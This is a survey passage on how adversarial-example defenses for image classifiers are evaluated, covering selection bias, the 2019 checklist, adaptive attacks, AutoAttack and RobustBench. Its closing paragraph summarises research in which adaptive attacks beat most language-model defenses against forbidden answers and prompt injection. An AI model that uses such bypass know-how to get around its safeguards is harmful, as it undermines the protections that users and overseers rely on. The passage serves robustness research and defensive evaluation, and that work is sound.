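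Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, kept the misclassified images when they tested a similar defense. They marked the undefended network's clean accuracy as a line on their graphs and said 76% was the most a reader could expect. Their combination of cropping and two other transformations scored between 65.3% and 70.5%, depending on the network, against Carlini and Wagner attacks computed on an undefended ResNet-50. When Prakash and colleagues compared this work with their own, they cited a "normalized" accuracy of 92.1%. Most of the gap between 98.0% and 70.5% comes from the different denominators.

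Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. They tested on 5,000 images that all four of their networks classified correctly, because they considered it less meaningful to attack images that were already misclassified. Each network therefore had 100% clean accuracy on these images before the defense was added. An image that four networks get right is probably easier than one that only a single network gets right, and it may also be harder to attack. This makes the effect of the stricter selection harder to correct for.

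An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 images correctly, and the other three networks agree with it on 650 of those. An attack leaves 585 of the 650 correct, but only 26 of the remaining 130:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 650 selected images | 90.0% |
| The same, multiplied by the clean accuracy of 78% | 70.2% |
| Actual accuracy over all 1,000 images | 61.1% |

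Multiplying by clean accuracy removes only part of the error, because the selected images are also more robust than the others.

For the attack that needed the most computation, Xie and colleagues cut the test set from 5,000 images to 500. Their best network kept 86.1% accuracy, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Athalye and colleagues reduced this defense and one other on ImageNet to 0% accuracy, so neither the small sample nor the selection of images was the main problem.

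For the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues wanted photographs that no participant could have trained on, so they collected new ones, labeled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Removing photographs that fail this check leaves only those that at least one ordinary network classifies correctly, and this selection is how clean accuracy in the competition could reach 97.9%. All entries were tested on the same photographs, so the ranking was fair, but the scores aren't comparable with accuracies on the validation set.

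Selection can also change a ranking when each network is scored only on the images it gets right itself. Dividing the untargeted results of Qin and colleagues at 16/255 by clean accuracy gives:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Plain | 64.1% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 11.9% |

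The local-linearity network moves from last place to first because the conditional rate ignores the 48.8% of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The differences are small enough to be noise, but conditional rates in general don't penalize a defense for lowering clean accuracy. The rate is still a reasonable measure of how much of a network's performance an attack destroys, as long as it is reported with the clean accuracy.

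### Choosing the best of several results

Random error turns into an upward bias when someone tries several versions of a defense and reports the best one. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests each on its own random sample. On average, the best of the ten will score about 57.7% with 100 images per sample, 52.4% with 1,000 and 50.3% with 50,000. Testing all the versions on the same images gives them mostly the same random error, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

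Xie and colleagues tested several denoising filters and reported the best one's accuracy on the same validation images they had used to choose it. With 50,000 images, selecting the filter this way can explain a few tenths of a point at most, much less than the 3.4-point gain they found under their longest attack. It would have been a more serious concern with 1,000 images. Prakash and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning their defense on 300 separate images. Tuning on so few images may lead to poor settings, but it doesn't inflate the final score, because those images aren't used to compute it.

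Trying many attacks and reporting the lowest accuracy is different, because every image that an attack causes the model to misclassify is a real failure, however many attempts it took.

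## The move to untargeted and adaptive testing

Carlini and colleagues published a guide to testing defenses in February 2019. Its nine authors included Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had helped develop logit pairing, and Athalye, who had helped break it. Over the next two years, other researchers added a standard attack, AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust any fixed test.

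### The 2019 checklist

The guide centers on a checklist of mistakes, which Carlini and colleagues sort into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Each mistake had already spoiled several evaluations.

They ask developers to specify a precise threat model and justify any limit on the size of the perturbation. The right attacker goal to test depends on how the classifier will be used. The developer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so a test aimed at that one label makes sense, but a general ImageNet classifier has no such label.

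The checklist recommends both targeted and untargeted attacks, but only among its special cases, and recommends that developers state which kind they used. It does not require a defense to pass an untargeted test. Xie and colleagues had stated that they used random targets, so their evaluation of feature denoising would have met the recommendation to name the attack type. It would have failed the item warning against testing only with the kind of attack used in training.

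To check that an attack has converged, the tester plots its success against the number of steps, at least for a few images, and sees whether the curve levels off. Carlini and colleagues also report that using at least ten random starting points had worked well in earlier studies.

For budgets, they suggest sanity tests that need no new attack. A larger budget must make the attack succeed more often, a very large one should push accuracy down to random guessing, and an unlimited one should always succeed. Several of the earlier ImageNet results fail checks on the list:

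| Check | Earlier result that fails it |
|---|---|
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | One-step training: 73.5% at 2/255, 74.5% at 8/255 |
| White-box attacks do better than transfer attacks | One-step training: 73.4% under white-box attack, 63.7% under transfer |
| More steps make no difference | Feature denoising: 55.7% after 10 steps, 42.6% after 2,000 |
| The released network is the one in the paper | Logit pairing: ResNet-50 released, Inception v3 reported |

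The last check saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues retested the defenses from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

They warned readers not to follow the list mechanically and called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every check, while some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all.

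### Thirteen defenses under adaptive attack

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defenses from recent machine-learning conferences. The share of defense papers that included adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the group got around all thirteen defenses, mostly with well-known techniques, and reduced the accuracy of most to that of a comparable undefended network. The developers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

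The group chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas and skipped others that seemed likely to fail for the same reason, so they weren't a random sample. But the group chose them before running the attacks and reported every case.

A footnote in the paper states a convention that the ImageNet evaluations of 2018 had not followed. Papers usually test new attacks in the targeted setting and new defenses in the untargeted setting, so that each faces the harder task. Kannan and colleagues had tested their defense against targeted attacks, which are easier to defend against.

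Many of the thirteen failures came from reusing an adaptive attack designed for another defense. ME-Net, for example, randomly discards many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers attacked it with a method that had broken similar defenses, but they didn't average over the random choices at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15% for the ordinary version and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained version. The same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. The attack used in its training was probably too weak, as in the one-step training of 2016.

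One of the broken defenses had also reported results on ImageNet. It is a detector, which rejects suspicious images, and it applies two tests:

1. It adds a little random noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much.
2. It attacks the image itself and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps.

The detector relies on the assumption that no adversarial example passes both tests. Its developers had tried to disprove this with an attack that combined four terms in one loss, but an attack can easily make progress on one such term and neglect the others. Tramèr and colleagues did it in two simple stages. They first ran 100 steps of PGD to get an image $x'$ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and then searched along the straight line back to the original $x$:

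$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Every point on the line between $x$ and $x'$ is within the budget if $x'$ is. Near $x'$, the image passes the noise test but is too hard to relabel. Closer to $x$, it eventually becomes too sensitive to noise. A point in between often passes both tests, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

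In the original evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another. This was a warning sign, because success rates with the two losses normally differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to the developers' code, which used the raw gradient instead of its sign. They concluded that attacks should be as simple as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails.

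Targets can help an untargeted test, as Tramèr and colleagues showed when they attacked another detector defense. It has a separate detector for each CIFAR-10 class, so an attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong class and then fool that class's detector. The developers' untargeted loss wasted effort on other detectors. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result, as in the MultiTargeted attack. Accuracy dropped from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for the other.

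### AutoAttack, component by component

Designing a new attack for every defense is slow, so other researchers looked for attacks that work well on many networks without adjustment. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced one in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. It starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves along the boundary between the two labels toward the original image. On the released logit-pairing network, with a perturbation limit of about 0.4/255, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 53.3% for carefully tuned PGD. In the targeted test, a variant of PGD did slightly better than the new attack. No single attack was best in every test, which is a reason to combine several.

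Croce and Hein did so in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. Its four components run with the same settings on every network:

| Component | Information used | Classes aimed at | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Gradients | None in particular | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, logit-ratio loss | Gradients | Nine likeliest wrong classes | 100 steps each |
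| FAB | Gradients | Nine likeliest wrong classes | 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | None in particular | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole allowed interval at once, so it can reach any allowed pixel value. Many of these values were out of reach in the ten-step test of logit pairing. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change then. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far and searches more finely around it.

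The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, can fail to guide an attack when a network is very confident. In the husky photograph example, the logits for "husky", "malamute" and "teapot" are 12, 9 and 1, so the network gives "husky" a probability of about 95% and the gradient is usable. If a developer multiplies all the logits by ten, every predicted label stays the same, but the probability of "husky" differs from 1 by only about $10^{-13}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

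**The logit-ratio loss** avoids this problem. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the husky, the value is −3/11, or about −0.27, both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that compares the correct class with one chosen class and has a slightly different denominator.

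The measured robustness of one CIFAR-10 defense, which had 81.3% clean accuracy, depended heavily on the attack's loss function. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, which would suggest near-perfect robustness, but the targeted version with a logit-ratio loss reduced it to 41.2%.

FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes, instead of using the full perturbation budget. An untargeted version would need gradients for every class at each step, which takes too much computation and memory on ImageNet. The targeted version needs gradients only for the correct class and the current target class.

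Square Attack makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it in the same way. If it succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any component produces any wrong label. The nine target classes only guide the search, so a run aimed at "malamute" also succeeds if the network predicts "wolf". Targeting helped on ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, untargeted Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss and five restarts left 32.0% accuracy, while nine targeted runs left 27.7%. The targeted runs used 900 steps in total, compared with 500 for the untargeted ones, so the extra steps may explain part of the difference.

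A random-target test picks its one target class regardless of which errors are likely. For a photo of a husky, the target will usually be something like "teapot", and "malamute" will go untested.

AutoAttack's targeted components try nine wrong classes per image. That is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet, so they can miss an ImageNet image that is vulnerable only to a class outside those nine.

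### How much inflation AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Croce and Hein noted that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong.

The table compares the developers' own figures with AutoAttack's for several networks from 2019 and 2020. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for the ImageNet network and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

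| Network | Dataset | Developers' figure | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and others (2019) | ImageNet | 33.4% | 29.2% | 4.2 points |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and others (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 53.3% | 49.3% | 4.0 points |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 41.5% | 4.7 points |
| Fast one-step training, Wong and others (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 43.2% | 2.9 points |
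| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0.0 points |
| Bilateral training (Wang and Zhang) | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 29.3 points |

For most of these networks, which rely on fairly standard adversarial training, the remaining inflation was about three to five points, much less than in the logit-pairing case. Qin and colleagues, whose figure held up, had already used the MultiTargeted attack on CIFAR-10, with 180 restarts per image. The ImageNet results for free training came from ordinary untargeted PGD, so they are probably a few points too high too.

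Wang and Zhang's defense lost half its reported accuracy, and a second version of it fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. These drops don't undermine their untargeted result for the plain ResNet-152, which Qin and colleagues closely matched. But the 7.4% that Wang and Zhang reported for their own ImageNet network under untargeted attack may well be too high.

### RobustBench and the current ImageNet results

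RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every network on its leaderboard. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use a budget of 4/255 and the same 5,000 randomly chosen validation images each time. They let networks differ in image size and cropping, which they treat as part of the design. The attack's randomness has little effect on the results. Over four runs on a ResNet-18, accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Sampling error is larger, about 0.6 points for an accuracy near 30%. The ResNet-50 in the first row of the table above scored 27.6% in Croce and Hein's earlier test on 1,000 images and 29.2% on these 5,000, a gap that the choice of images could easily explain.

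A defense can enter only if its network has usable gradients, gives the same answer each time and runs no optimization loop when it classifies an image. Defenses that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the network more robust. Random resizing and pixel deflection, two of the earlier ImageNet defenses, would be ineligible because they randomize their inputs.

In the list of downloadable ImageNet models from Croce and colleagues, as it stood in May 2026, these were some of the results:

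| Network | Year of entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| Swin-L (Liu and others) | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh and others) | 2023 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman and others) | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and others) | 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong and others) | 2020 | 55.6% | 26.2% |
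| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 76.5% | 0.0% |

The best result has doubled since 2019 under the same attack and budget. Much of the gain came with newer network designs and the training methods developed for them. The top sixteen entries all use transformers or the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T is about the size of a ResNet-50 but scores 14.5 points higher than the best ResNet-50 on the list. The first Swin-L leads the second by six images out of 5,000, which is too few to rank them.

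One-step training had failed badly on ImageNet in 2016, but it can produce real robustness there as well as on small images. Wong and others trained their network with FGSM from random starting points, and it classified 26.2% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, as the table shows.

The top score of 59.7% is close to the 55.7% that Xie and colleagues reported for feature denoising in 2018, but in the newer test any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, which is much harder to defend against, and the perturbation budget is a quarter the size. The list has no results at 16/255, the budget used in 2018.

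The most robust networks now have slightly higher clean accuracy than an undefended ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 is a much older design. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds the ordinary networks that RobustBench lacks for comparison. Measured against these, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over the years but is still substantial.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The main argument for a fixed test is that it makes results comparable. If every network faces the same attack, developers can't make their own look better by choosing a weak attack. RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as very useful, but also as time-consuming and impossible to standardize by definition. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on other researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, and too few did. Without a standard test, many defenses would probably never be attacked by anyone but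 their own developers.

For networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, a fixed test also seems to overstate robustness very little. Adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the three leading CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points in their developers' own tests.

AutoAttack is less reliable on unusual defenses. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. A group can do this unintentionally if it tries many ideas and keeps those that score best under AutoAttack, because it will sometimes keep one that merely interferes with the attack. Four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been tested with AutoAttack, which only partially broke two that they broke completely. AutoAttack can't run directly on many other defenses, such as detectors.

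One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, which makes the network's output jump at tiny changes in the image. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Users who see the warning know to try something else, but it won't appear if the defense also defeats Square Attack.

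Gradients can also send an attack the wrong way in ways that are harder to spot. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied the loss that Qin and colleagues had used for untargeted attacks, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one. Suppose an attacker can move a single input number left or right. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly at first, but never changes the label. Moving left raises the wrong logit slowly at first, but eventually changes the label. The combined gradient points right, so the attack fails, although following the gradient of the wrong logit alone would have changed the label.

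The attack by Ma and colleagues therefore uses only one of the two loss terms in its first stage, then switches to the full loss. It lowered the accuracy of 6 of 17 defenses by over 2 points more than the best single attack they had tried before. An ensemble version was stronger than AutoAttack on most of the 17. They also identified label smoothing as a major cause of the problem, which adds to the doubts about Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothing results.

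Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that no single loss works best on every network. Switching between losses during a run beat each loss on its own for all 25 networks they tested, including four on ImageNet. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice of AutoAttack's components with an automatic search for a good combination. These results are reasons to improve the standard attack, but the more basic objection still applies, because developers can overfit to an improved standard too.

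Adaptive tests have a different weakness in that they depend on the tester's skill and persistence. Nearly all the developers of the thirteen defenses had tried adaptive attacks but missed the ones that worked. When such an attack fails, a reader can't easily tell whether the defense is strong or the tester missed something. Even expert testers have to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the class-by-class detectors to 11% and 37% accuracy and argued that a much lower figure was unlikely, partly because more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. That judgment is reasonable, but another team might have decided differently, so scores from different teams aren't directly comparable.

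Fixed tests can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard's entry rules may discourage work on the defenses they exclude, such as randomized ones. They leave these defenses out to keep the ranking reliable, and plan to relax the rules if someone finds a dependable standard test for them.

Antoniou and colleagues describe a consensus in which developers run AutoAttack first and can then add adaptive attacks aimed at their defense's weaknesses. RobustBench accepts adaptive attack results from outsiders and lists the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure. Using the lowest accuracy is sound for each network, but it makes the ranking somewhat less fair, because popular defenses attract more attackers and may therefore end up with tighter bounds than obscure ones.

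Researchers have also made the case for adaptive testing of language-model defenses, which are meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers and to stop hidden instructions in documents from taking control of a model. Carlini and colleagues had noted in 2019 that text consists of discrete units, so an attacker can't nudge every value slightly, as with an image. Prompts also have no agreed perturbation budget. But testing a defense on a fixed list of known attack prompts has the same drawback as testing an image classifier with an attack designed for another defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a group that included Carlini and Tramèr adapted its attacks to twelve recent defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.
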